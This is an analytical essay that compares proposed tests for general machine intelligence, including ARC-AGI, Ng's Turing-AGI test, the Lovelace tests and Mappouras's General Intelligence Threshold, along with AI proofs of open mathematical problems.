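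*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best models scored below 1% on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how models were failing at the time. Some noticed what an action did but didn't work out the general rule. Others mistook the environment for a game they knew from training, or completed a level without learning anything they could use in the next.

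Chollet's formula is a reason for caution about the new scores. ARC-AGI-3 counts a model's actions inside a game but can't count what the model learned beforehand, so a developer who trained a model on thousands of similar games would be raising its skill in the way Chollet objected to. The competition entries give some idea of how much engineering can raise scores. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3, on the public leaderboards, using a freely available language model without internet access. Frieder did not train it on the test games, but the system included many components built for this kind of task, such as agents that write and test candidate programs, and files where an agent records the rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder credits the result to the combination of many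 such choices.

A moderate score needs little generality, because much simpler programs can reach one. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from a program with no neural network, at $0.000035 a puzzle. Faisal mentions a model of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 36%. Neither program comes near the 90s, though, and a model that scores that high and also does well at games it has to explore is probably quite good at inferring unfamiliar rules.

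These worlds still have fixed rules and definite goals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the September result impressive but not proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks and the best performance where a program can check the answer.

### The case that general intelligence is already here

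Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks had argued in *Nature* in February 2026, before any of those ARC-AGI-3 scores, that language models were already generally intelligent. (Leon Bergen, a linguist, is a different person from Benjamin Bergen, who ran the Turing test experiments.)

They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. No individual person can do all of them, so it would be unfair to demand that of a machine. People also judge one another's intelligence from conversation and behaviour alone. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", they write in a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, and they think the same applies to machines. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can still recognise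 clear cases.

They offered three tiers of evidence instead of a single test, as Johnson summarises. The lowest tier, at the level of the Turing test, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best models had already reached the first two tiers, which is more evidence than we require before crediting another person with general intelligence.

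Chen and colleagues spend much of the article answering objections. They answer the complaint that models invent facts by saying that people have false memories and assert them confidently. Their reply to the complaint that models wait for instructions is that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that answers correctly when asked, would be intelligent without setting itself any goals. They answer the complaint that models need far more data than children by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a year.

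The chess example puts them directly at odds with Chollet, who denies that intelligence is the same thing as skill. He could agree that the two masters play equally well and add that the faster learner is probably more intelligent. The example shows that skill, once acquired, doesn't depend on how long it took to acquire, but it can't show that skill and intelligence are the same.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave the strongest reply, in a comment at Daily Nous. He starts with a lookup table like Block's and thinks it doesn't matter that the table wouldn't fit in the universe. He argues that once an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour in principle, how small it could be is an open question, and he thinks language models have shown that it can be quite small. That last step is weak because it assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to establish.

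His better point is that people can apply the same standard of evidence to humans and machines and still reach different conclusions. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance. But if they learned that people had been working hard to make convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough, and looking more closely would not be prejudice. Likewise, intelligent-sounding answers from an unaided human are excellent evidence of intelligence, because a human has hardly any other way to produce them. The same answers are weaker evidence when they come from a machine trained on enormous quantities of human writing.

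This is a good reason to ask more of a machine than of a neighbour, but it becomes weaker as the tasks become less like the training data. Imitation explains a model's small talk much better than it explains success at a game that its makers had never seen. Maudlin would not be persuaded by performance alone, however good. When another commenter asked him about this, he answered "No, of course not". He thinks intelligence involves doing something suitably similar to what people do when they think, and he would more readily attribute it to an alien that had evolved than to a machine. He therefore places a loose requirement on the process, whereas Chen and colleagues explicitly reject any requirement that intelligence follow the human model. They and Maudlin are largely arguing about different properties.

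Daniel Story, another commenter, found a problem that doesn't depend on Maudlin's view of intelligence. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as "anthropocentric bias". If controlling one's movements is among the cognitive tasks that humans perform, their own definition gives it some weight. The word "almost" in the definition may let them leave it out, but that would be a large exception.

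### Ng's test by unfamiliar work

The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a more practical test, the Turing-AGI test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* in January 2026 (Ng, 2026). The subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the subject to do through that computer. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with continuing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

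Ng wants a judge mainly because developers end up tuning their models to any fixed set of questions, even if only indirectly. A judge can set work the developers did not foresee. He also thinks it is better to ask for useful work than for deception. In the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, programs that simulated typing errors did better with judges.

The test would leave several things undecided, including how many kinds of work a machine must pass. Ng accepts the ability to do any intellectual task a human can as a reasonable definition of AGI, and one good week in a call centre is very weak evidence of that. Suppose a judge picked jobs at random and a machine could do nine in ten of them. It would pass ten in a row about 35% of the time, and the judge would need 29 jobs to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. At several days a job, this would take months. No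 individual person could pass either, because each job would call for a different skilled professional, so the machine would be competing with a whole workforce.

Passing also wouldn't show whether the machine had learned the job during the test. Call-centre work is unfamiliar to most physicists, but a language model may have read thousands of transcripts and manuals. To test learning, a judge would have to invent a job, or at least change an existing job's rules in ways that no manual describes. The test wouldn't show how the machine did the work either. That doesn't matter if the aim is to test usefulness, but it means the test can't be used to identify human-like intelligence.

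### Moving the goalposts

Ng complains that companies that announce AGI is near usually justify the claim by setting a much lower bar than the public has in mind. The more familiar charge is that sceptics keep raising the bar. John McCarthy is said to have quipped, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore," and chess is the standard example.

People move the goalposts if they say a result would be enough for AGI and then retract that claim when a machine achieves it. But people who had treated chess skill only as evidence of intelligence, not as proof, could reasonably give it less weight after Deep Blue won through fast search and expert tuning.

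ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of the charge of moving the goalposts because its makers committed themselves in advance. Soon after the launch, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. Scores then rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about six months. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress and admitted it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems. It declined to call the result AGI, but this was not moving the goalposts, because it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

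The charge has more force against the series as a whole. ARC Prize says it measures the remaining gap between current AI and AGI, and whenever machines close one gap it looks for another. Some result ought to end that search, and the foundation's definition of AGI provides one. It requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the gap would be closed if nobody could find a skill that ordinary people learn more efficiently than machines. But Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test invention, with tasks that require new ideas. If "new" means new to the person having the idea, that is consistent with the definition. If it means new to the world, most people would fail, and ARC Prize would be requiring more of machines than its definition does.

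### Whether a program reasons as people do

Human-like intelligence requires a different kind of test. In 2023, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and the cognitive scientist Marco Ragni proposed replacing Turing's test with one that checks whether a program reasons the way humans do. Nanowerk's *Redefining the quest for artificial intelligence* (2023) describes its three steps.

1. Give the program a series of psychological experiments in which human reasoning departs from standard logic.
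2. Ask the program to explain how it reached its conclusions, to see whether it has some understanding of its own reasoning.
3. Examine the source code for components that are known to simulate human performance, such as one system for rapid inferences and another for deliberate reasoning.

The first step relies on people's inferences having a characteristic pattern. For instance, someone who hears that there is tea or coffee will conclude that there may be tea and that there may be coffee. Neither conclusion follows in standard logic, because "tea or coffee" would be true even if tea were impossible, as long as there was coffee. A program that applied standard logic perfectly would therefore be recognizable as a machine, much as Turing's machine would have been if it had added too accurately.

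Language models make the first two steps less informative than they once were. A model trained on the psychological literature could reproduce the human pattern without reasoning as humans do, and could write a plausible explanation because its training data contains many. People's accounts of their own reasoning aren't always reliable either. So the test depends mostly on the third step, which is also the hardest to carry out. A language model's code mainly describes how to multiply and combine large arrays of numbers. Whatever reasoning the model does depends on billions of learned parameters, and reading the code won't reveal whether any of them amount to a system for rapid inferences. Investigators would have to study the trained network itself. Marcus similarly complained that outsiders knew little about how GPT-6 Astra works.

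The third step also requires a correct theory of how people reason, and psychologists don't all agree on one. If the theory is wrong, a program could match it perfectly and still not reason as people do.

Even a perfect result would not show whether a system is general. A small program that could only draw conclusions from sentences about tea and coffee could do well on all three steps if it made the same mistakes as a person, for the same reasons.

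### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) discuss the opposite case, a machine with broad abilities and an unfamiliar way of working. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Intelligence is *familiar* to the extent that it resembles ours and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. They also separate outward familiarity, which means acting as people do on tasks that need intelligence, from inward familiarity, which means doing so by the same cognitive mechanisms. The Turing test checks only for outward familiarity, and only in speech.

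They expect machines to be strange in both ways. Evolution shaped the minds of people, dogs and even octopuses to find food and mates. Language models have a different architecture, no such history, and goals that their makers imposed. They probably won't have the same strengths and weaknesses as people, and are more likely to combine superhuman abilities with odd mistakes, sometimes in the same field.

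If so, there may be no good answer to whether a machine is above or below the human level. To rank minds on one scale, someone has to decide how much each ability counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any choice would be arbitrary. For example, GPT-5 got 57 points out of 100 on the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, with none of the ten points for long-term memory storage. Its score would be 63% (57 out of 90) if memory storage didn't count, and 52% (57 out of 110) if it counted double. It would be hard to show that one of these weightings is the right one.

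A system that did better than another at everything would be more capable on any weighting, so the argument doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. The choice of weights also matters less as machines lose their weaknesses. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't expect the weaknesses to disappear completely, and they recommend giving up the idea of a progression from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence.

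Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view also changes how to interpret a machine's mistakes. Researchers can make an image-recognition program confidently mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and others suggesting that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, whereas critics have taken the errors to show that the programs understand nothing. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from those that people lack general intelligence.

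GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 fits the description of strange intelligence quite well. It kept track of one game in its own compressed notation, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote software for each game, including separate programs for finding its way through a maze, fighting guards and predicting the movements of patrols. Very few people would play a small puzzle game this way. The number of levels Astra completed is enough to judge whether it can master unfamiliar games, but its notes and software are far more useful than its score for judging whether it thinks as people do. Test-makers have to say which of these questions a test is for, because the same performance can be good evidence of generality and evidence against human-likeness.

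Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that we shouldn't infer broad abilities from success at one type of task, or a lack of them from one bizarre failure. This is slightly too strict, because success at one task is evidence of ability at another if the two abilities tend to go together in machines. But abilities that go together in people don't necessarily go together in machines. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, was doing badly at simple puzzle games. This was partly because the standard set-up discarded the model's reasoning as it played. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning and condense its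 earlier work, help that a human mathematician able to prove the conjecture would not have needed.

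## Tests that ask for something the machine was not given

A developer can prepare a model for ARC-AGI by training it on similar games, and for Ng's call-centre job by training it on manuals. Some researchers have therefore proposed tests of *origination*, which means producing something that neither the machine's designers nor its training data supplied. These tests require a machine to do what Lady Lovelace said the Analytical Engine could not. The proof criterion is also a test of origination.

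### The Lovelace test

In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that the Turing test encouraged people to build programs that trick the judges. Their alternative depends on what the machine's designers know about it. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives the conditions as follows:

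1. The machine produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output comes from processes that the machine can repeat, and is not a fluke such as a hardware error.
3. The designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

Language models meet the second condition easily. They choose tokens partly at random, but a developer can rerun a model with the same random numbers and get the same output.

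The third condition is the hardest to meet, at least for older kinds of program. A designer who wrote a story-writing program's plots and phrases by hand can explain every story it produces, so the program fails. The condition is much harder to apply to neural networks, because nobody writes their rules and "explain" could mean very different things.

If any complete account of the mechanism counts as an explanation, no program can pass, because a designer can record every arithmetic operation behind an output. LLaMa-3.1-405B performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 800 billion, so someone doing one a second with pencil and paper would need about 25,000 years to reproduce a single token. The record of those operations would still be an explanation of a kind. Riedl mentions the objection that the test is unbeatable because anyone able to build the machine could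 also explain its output, given enough time. He thinks this applies to learning systems too, because one can deduce what data the machine must have needed.

Suppose instead that an explanation has to be one a person could follow, such as why the model gave this answer and not another. Designers of language models can rarely explain even ordinary outputs this way, so almost everything would pass, including mistakes. A model that gave the same wrong date for a battle every time, for no reason its designers could find, would meet all three conditions. The test would then mostly measure the designers' ignorance, and a machine that counted as creative in 2026 might no longer count as creative in 2030 because researchers had found a better way to study it.

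Robert Marks, an engineer who supports the Lovelace test, uses a standard somewhere between the two. He hosts a podcast for Mind Matters, a website of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. In Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Definitively Proving Creativity in AI* (2025), he distinguishes creativity from surprise. A program that searches a billion possibilities may return one he didn't expect, but he can see afterward that it did what he told it to do. This distinction works for a simple search program, but it is less clear how to apply it to a language model that has found a proof. Saying that the model learned from many earlier proofs and tried many approaches explains the result in some sense, but the same would be about equally true of a mathematician.

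Marks's guest, Georgios Mappouras, a computer engineer in Silicon Valley, had much the same complaint. Even if a tester knows what information a machine started with, it is unclear how much of it the tester can point to before the result counts as explained. Mappouras also noted that anyone who deliberately designed a creative machine would presumably know how it worked, so the machine would fail the Lovelace test.

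### Riedl's replacement for the third condition

The Lovelace 2.0 test, proposed by Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, drops the requirement that nobody can explain the output. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints in ordinary language. The machine has to produce an artefact that meets all of them. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens carry off the boy, leaving the girl and a talking cat to save the world. The result need not be better than what an unskilled person could make. A referee familiar with the type of artefact vetoes any request that would be unrealistic for an average human.

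The constraints replace the old third condition. If an evaluator has 100 options for each of ten constraints, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible requests, so the machine is very unlikely to have read a story that fits. The evaluator can also choose constraints she expects the machine to fail to meet. If the machine succeeds anyway, she will be surprised, however well its makers understand it.

To compare machines, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each round until the machine fails. The score is the number of rounds passed, averaged across evaluators. For example, a machine that fails in rounds 4, 6 and 8 with three evaluators has passed 3, 5 and 7 rounds, so it scores 5. (Riedl's formula averages the failing rounds, which would give 6, but he describes the result as the number of challenges passed.) Riedl sets no score at which a machine counts as intelligent.

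In 2014 Riedl wrote that no story generator could pass the test. Chatbots now routinely handle requests like the one about the talking cat, but it's hard to imagine this persuading a modern Lovelace, because aliens and talking cats are familiar from other stories and it was the evaluator who thought of combining them. The test is better evidence of the ordinary abilities that Riedl argues are needed to write fiction, including common sense, planning and an understanding of other minds.

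Lovelace 2.0 would exclude the proof criterion altogether. No average human could prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the referee would have to veto it.

### The General Intelligence Threshold

In *Turing Test 2.0*, Mappouras (2025) tries to say exactly what a machine starts with and what it adds. He divides the information in a system into two sets: *functional information*, *F*, which the system can use to complete tasks, and *non-functional information*, *N*, which it contains but can't yet use.

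Mappouras's favourite illustration is the legend of Newton's apple. Everyone already knew that apples fall, but could do little with that fact. Newton concluded that objects attract one another, which let him predict how the planets move. Mappouras defines general intelligence as the ability to generate new functional information in this way. A system reaches the General Intelligence Threshold when it completes even one task that it previously could not, without getting the necessary information from outside.

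To build a test, the examiner chooses a task *T* and identifies the information *i* that the system would need for it. The test must then follow three rules:

1. *i* ⊆ *N*. The system already contains the necessary information in a form it cannot use.
2. *i* ∩ *F* = ∅. None of that information is among what the system can already use.
3. Nobody gives the system any new information during the test.

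If the system now completes *T*, it must have made *i* functional by itself.

The information only has to be new to the system, not to the world, but the system must remember it. Mappouras gives an example in ID the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence* (2026), a rebroadcast of his interviews with Marks. A program can find an item in a list by checking every entry. Told that the list is in order, it should work out that it can check the middle entry, discard the half where the item cannot be, and repeat. For a million entries, this takes at most 20 checks instead of up to a million. The program should still know the method if someone asks again a year later.

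This requirement guards against lucky guesses, but it may be too strict for language models. A model without long-term memory, such as GPT-5, might work out the faster search in one conversation, lose it when the conversation ended, and work it out again whenever anyone asked. Reliably rediscovering the search seems at least as good a sign of intelligence as remembering it.

Mappouras also suggests two ways of ranking systems that have passed. The "Prodigy" method ranks them by how little information they needed in *F* and *N*, and the "Genius" method ranks them by how fast they solved the task. The "Prodigy" method is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency, although Mappouras uses it only to compare systems that have already passed.

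### The Enigma example

Mappouras's example is Alan Turing's wartime work on Enigma, the machine the German military used to encrypt its messages. The system is Turing, and the task *T* is to decode the messages efficiently. *F* includes the way Enigma encrypts text, and *N* includes the intercepted messages. The new information *i* is the observation that certain phrases recur in German communications. The codebreakers could greatly reduce the number of possibilities by concentrating on those phrases. Mappouras notes that Turing could not have obtained *i* from the messages if they had contained no such patterns.

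Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, which let codebreakers combine their knowledge of the machine with their knowledge of recurring phrases. If they suspected that a message contained a particular 20-letter phrase, they could slide the phrase along the encrypted text and reject any position where a letter matched the one above it. A wrong position would survive this check with probability of about (25/26)²⁰, or 46%, so they could reject more than half of the wrong positions immediately. They could then test the machine's settings against the phrase at the remaining positions.

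The rules also fit this real discovery only loosely. The intercepted messages were strings of scrambled letters, and none stated that German operators repeated themselves. So "*i* ⊆ *N*" can only mean that someone could derive the observation from *N* with the help of other knowledge. The approach was also not entirely new to *F*, since codebreakers had been guessing at probable words for centuries. Part of Turing's contribution was to design a machine that exploited such guesses quickly. Whether Turing satisfies the second rule depends on how finely the examiner divides up what Turing already knew.

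### Clocks and stop signs

In the first half of 2025, Mappouras tried his framework on four chatbots: ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), xAI's Grok 3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta AI (running Llama 4).

One test was to draw an analogue clock showing half past six. To check the first rule, he repeatedly asked each chatbot how such a clock works and where its hands point at 6:30, and all of them answered correctly every time. For the second, he assumed that the models had not learned to draw 6:30 directly, because most clock pictures on the web show about ten past ten or ten to three, which people find attractive. For the third, he used the same versions of the models throughout.

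Most of the clocks that the chatbots drew had their hands in the positions usually shown in advertisements. Grok, Gemini and Meta AI never drew 6:30 correctly, even with reminders of how clocks work and explanations of their mistakes. With that help, ChatGPT sometimes drew a single hand pointing at six, which is still wrong because at 6:30 the minute hand points at six and the hour hand is halfway between six and seven.

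The other test was to draw a stop sign with six sides instead of eight. All four chatbots could describe a stop sign and a hexagon, but Grok, Gemini and Meta AI drew octagons, some of them lopsided. ChatGPT sometimes succeeded after prompting and correction, but failed again in a new conversation. Mappouras says other requests like this, such as a triangular computer screen or a car with five wheels, gave similar results.

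Mappouras seems to have broken his own third rule by making corrections, since he had promised to give no feedback. ChatGPT therefore would not have passed even if it had drawn the hexagons consistently.

He concludes that the models had "zero understanding of their own responses". The results don't support a conclusion that strong. A chatbot may hand a request to an image generator that is poorly connected to whatever produced the written description. The failures show that information available for one task was not available for another. That is a weakness, but people have similar ones, and many who can describe a bicycle can't draw one that would work.

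The same problem affects the thought experiment that gave Mappouras the idea. He imagines someone passing a note into Searle's Chinese room that gives the door's password in Chinese. The person inside can write a sensible reply by following the rulebook, but can't use the password to escape. Mappouras takes this to show that neither the person nor the whole system understands Chinese. But the rulebook covers only replies. If it also listed which door buttons to press when certain characters arrived, the person could get out without understanding any more Chinese.

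In Mind Matters' *A New Test to Measure Understanding in AI Models* (2025), Mappouras said that failures on the picture tests would very likely disappear as developers added what was missing, but that this wouldn't count as a pass because the new pictures would have come from outside the model. So a newer model that draws a clock at 6:30 perfectly has not passed unless someone can show that it didn't learn from pictures of clocks at 6:30. This makes the tests nearly useless for detecting progress, and Mappouras proposed two others that control the training data.

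### Controlling what the machine learns from

In the *single-discipline test*, developers train a model on one field as it stood at some date. If *F* is the functional information in the field at that date and *F′* is the functional information in it today, then *I* = *F′* − *F* is what people have added since. The model passes if and only if it generates some part of *I*. A model trained only on music up to the 1800s would pass if it produced a later genre. In the interviews, Mappouras prefers physics. Someone had asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether GPT-5 could reach Einstein's theory of gravity given only older physics. Mappouras would accept any advance made after Newton.

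The examiner has the advantage of knowing roughly what to look for. But taken literally, the definition excludes anything that people haven't thought of yet. A model that invented a kind of music unknown even today would fail, because its invention would lie outside *F′*. In the arts the test may also be too easy. Noise music is a twentieth-century genre, so a broken model that produced only static might get credit for inventing it. Physics and mathematics are better choices because an examiner can check whether an idea works. Mappouras admits that it would still be hard to assemble everything people knew at the time, and easy to include later material by accident.

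Mappouras's *generational test* avoids historical data. Developers train a second model only on data that a first model generated, then train a third only on data from the second, and so on. A later model reaches the threshold if it keeps the first model's abilities and can also solve a task that the first couldn't. He says this is probably the ultimate test.

Other researchers had already tried to automate training by training models on the output of earlier models. In the experiments Mappouras cites, the models got worse with each generation and eventually produced only noise, a failure called model collapse. Mixing in fresh human data can prevent the collapse, but it breaks the rule against outside information. He treats this as further evidence that current AI can't generate new functional information.

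Model collapse is not inevitable, however, if something separates the good outputs from the bad. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with the rules of the board game Go and made random moves. It repeatedly learned from games that its earlier versions had played against themselves. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The rules it was given determine who has won each game, so the results were not outside information. AlphaGo Zero therefore seems to pass the generational test, although it could only play Go.

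A proof checker can do the same job in mathematics. If a model can prove a statement in 1% of its attempts, 500 attempts will include at least one correct proof about 99% of the time. The checker identifies the correct proof, and the developer can train the next model on it. The checker contributes no mathematical ideas, only a verdict on each attempt. Mappouras's rules don't make clear whether such a verdict counts as information from outside.

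### Open problems as the test

Marks proposed the test closest to the proof criterion of all those connected with the General Intelligence Threshold. The mid-2025 text of Mappouras's paper does not discuss open problems. In the interview that ID the Future rebroadcast, Marks worried that an answer might look creative when the model had found it in its training data. He pointed out that the training data could not contain solutions to the open problems of mathematics, because nobody had solved them. He thought that an AI solution to the twin prime conjecture, the Collatz conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis would be "indisputable proof that AI was creative".

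Mind Matters' own summary, *Measuring Machine Intelligence Using Turing Test 2.0* (2025), says that solving such a problem would be "strong evidence" that the system had crossed the threshold into true intelligence. This is more cautious than the original claim about the strength of the evidence, but bolder about what it is evidence for, since someone could accept that a machine has been creative in mathematics and still deny that it has general intelligence. The summary also requires a breakthrough that is not traceable to "human scaffolding", which matters for the Riemann proof because a mathematician worked on it with Claude.

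Mappouras agreed with Marks but worried that someone else might have found the proof first and put it on the internet, where the model could have learned it. He would therefore rather train a model on older knowledge and disconnect it from the internet. The worry is reasonable for an obscure problem but not very plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, because the million-dollar prize would have given anyone with a proof good reason to announce it.

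Another advantage of open problems is that a questioner can't give away the answer, because nobody knows it, though a collaborator can still supply ideas. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do mathematics by tapping out answers with his hoof. He kept answering correctly, so more questions of the same sort would not have exposed him. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been responding to small movements that people made as he reached the right number. In an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used Hans as a warning about how people assess intelligence.

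Marks's proposal is also useful in arguments about moving the goalposts. He believes that the mind is more than the brain, and he told Mappouras that he didn't think computers would ever make a discovery like Newton's. Yet he named the Riemann hypothesis as a test in September 2025, fourteen months before the proof. Someone who shares his view of creativity can't easily dismiss the proof by saying that mathematics was never a fair test.

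### An argument that no machine can pass

Mappouras told Marks that he saw no way for a machine to pass his test, but that he wanted to leave the possibility open so critics couldn't say he had defined intelligence to exclude machines. In December 2025, however, in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides offered a formal proof that no machine can pass. They argue that no algorithm can demonstrate a functional capability it did not already contain, and that because every AI model is an algorithm, none can be truly creative in any field.

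Much depends on what "already present" means. A short program can list every possible string of symbols in order of length and run a proof checker on each. Given enough time, it would find a proof of any provable statement, including the Riemann hypothesis if it has a proof. This is hopeless in practice, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of length 1,000. If the ability to find such a proof was already present in the short program, then "already present" covers every theorem anyone could prove, and finding a proof is never a new capability. Otherwise, an algorithm can apparently gain capabilities by running.

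Mappouras and Rossides accept that machines can produce combinations and permutations of existing capabilities. A formal proof is a combination of permitted steps, so their conclusion is compatible with a machine proving every famous conjecture in mathematics, and we can't learn from it what a human mathematician does that the machine doesn't. In 1950 Turing had already criticised the underlying mistake, which is to assume that working out the consequences of what one already has is no achievement.

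### Telling *F* from *N*

Even if a machine could pass in principle, an examiner has to know which information belongs in *F* and which in *N*, and that depends on the task. In the clock test, Mappouras inferred that a model contained the necessary information because it described the hands correctly. But the model used that information to answer his question, so the information was functional (*F*) for describing clocks and non-functional (*N*) only for drawing them. The rules make sense only if the examiner says which task they concern.

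For most tasks, the only outward sign that *i* is missing from *F* is that the machine fails at *T*. So in a fair test, the examiner should first establish that the machine can't do the task, and then find that it can without having been given anything new. A few failures aren't enough to establish that it can't. A machine that succeeds one time in ten will fail twenty times in a row about 12% of the time, and if it later succeeds, the examiner may mistake an old, unreliable ability for a new one. Ability is a matter of degree, but in Mappouras's sets every piece of information is either in or out.

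When the problem is open, it is fairly safe to assume that *F* contained no complete proof, because none existed. But the proof may depend on a method from a little-known paper, and the model may already have been able to apply that method. Then only the last part of *i* was new, and the examiner would need to know the mathematical literature very well to judge how large that part was. The first rule doesn't help, because any provable theorem can be derived from axioms that the model already contains.

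### Whether one pass is enough

Mappouras thinks a system needs to pass only one of his tests to show general intelligence, and that failing one doesn't rule it out. He reasons that a person may be good at mathematics and poor at physics, or show intelligence only in sport, and that we don't ask people to be brilliant at everything. In his view, one new ability shows that the system can generate functional information.

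The best support for his view is the contrast he draws between running and inventing Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The method replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing by the smaller, and repeats until nothing is left over. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. A computer can do this millions of times without anyone thinking it intelligent, but we would credit the method's inventor with intelligence even if they never invented anything else.

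The contrast is why counting passes is the wrong way to measure invention. A long, correct proof is also hard to attribute to luck, so a single one can be strong evidence that a machine has real mathematical ability. But one proof can't rule out that the ability is narrow. AlphaGo Zero found new and very strong ways to play Go without having any general competence. We take an ancient mathematician's invention as a sign of unusual intelligence in someone who had general intelligence anyway, because we already know that the mathematician could talk, cook and find the way home.

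Mappouras could accept this and say that AlphaGo Zero reached the General Intelligence Threshold in 2017. His definition seems to require it, since any amount of new functional information is enough. But then a machine that can do only one thing could have general intelligence, whereas the usual definitions of AGI use "general" to mean breadth.

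## What AI systems have proved since 2025

In mid-2025, the main news about AI and mathematics was that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). Olympiad organisers know the answers in advance, but from May 2026 AI systems began to settle well-known questions that nobody had answered. Human involvement ranged from a single prompt to weeks of expert guidance, which affects how much we can infer about the machine from a proof.

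### Unit distances and Ramsey numbers

The first of these questions came from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2*n* pairs, because most points have four neighbours at that distance and each pair uses two points. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, most points in a large grid have 12 others at unit distance, including the one three steps across and four steps up (since 3² + 4² = 5²). That gives nearly 6*n* pairs. Even finer grids can raise the multiple of *n*, but very slowly.

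Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this. More exactly, he conjectured that for any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, the largest possible number of pairs is below *n* to that power once *n* is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved the conjecture, so for some fixed power above 1 there are ever larger arrangements with more pairs than *n* to that power. Williams calls this the first time a language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem.

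Early in August OpenAI announced ten more results, from an internal version of its model Astra. One concerned Ramsey numbers. Among any six people there are always three who all know each other or three who are all strangers, while five people can avoid both. With three possible relationships instead of two, the number needed rises from 6 to 17. The model proved that with *k* relationships it grows faster than *c*ᵏ for any fixed number *c*. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he had not necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime. (Timothy Gowers is a Fields medallist who has worked on related problems.)

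According to OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of one of its existing models. People then used Astra to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

### Zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. They thin out at a predictable average rate, and under the hypothesis their actual distribution never strays too far from that rate (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't exceed about 550, and for larger *x* the limit grows only slightly faster than √*x*.

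Stated exactly, the hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, the function equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Each point where the function equals zero corrects the estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number. The hypothesis is that all the zeros relevant to the primes have a real part of ½, so they lie on a single vertical line.

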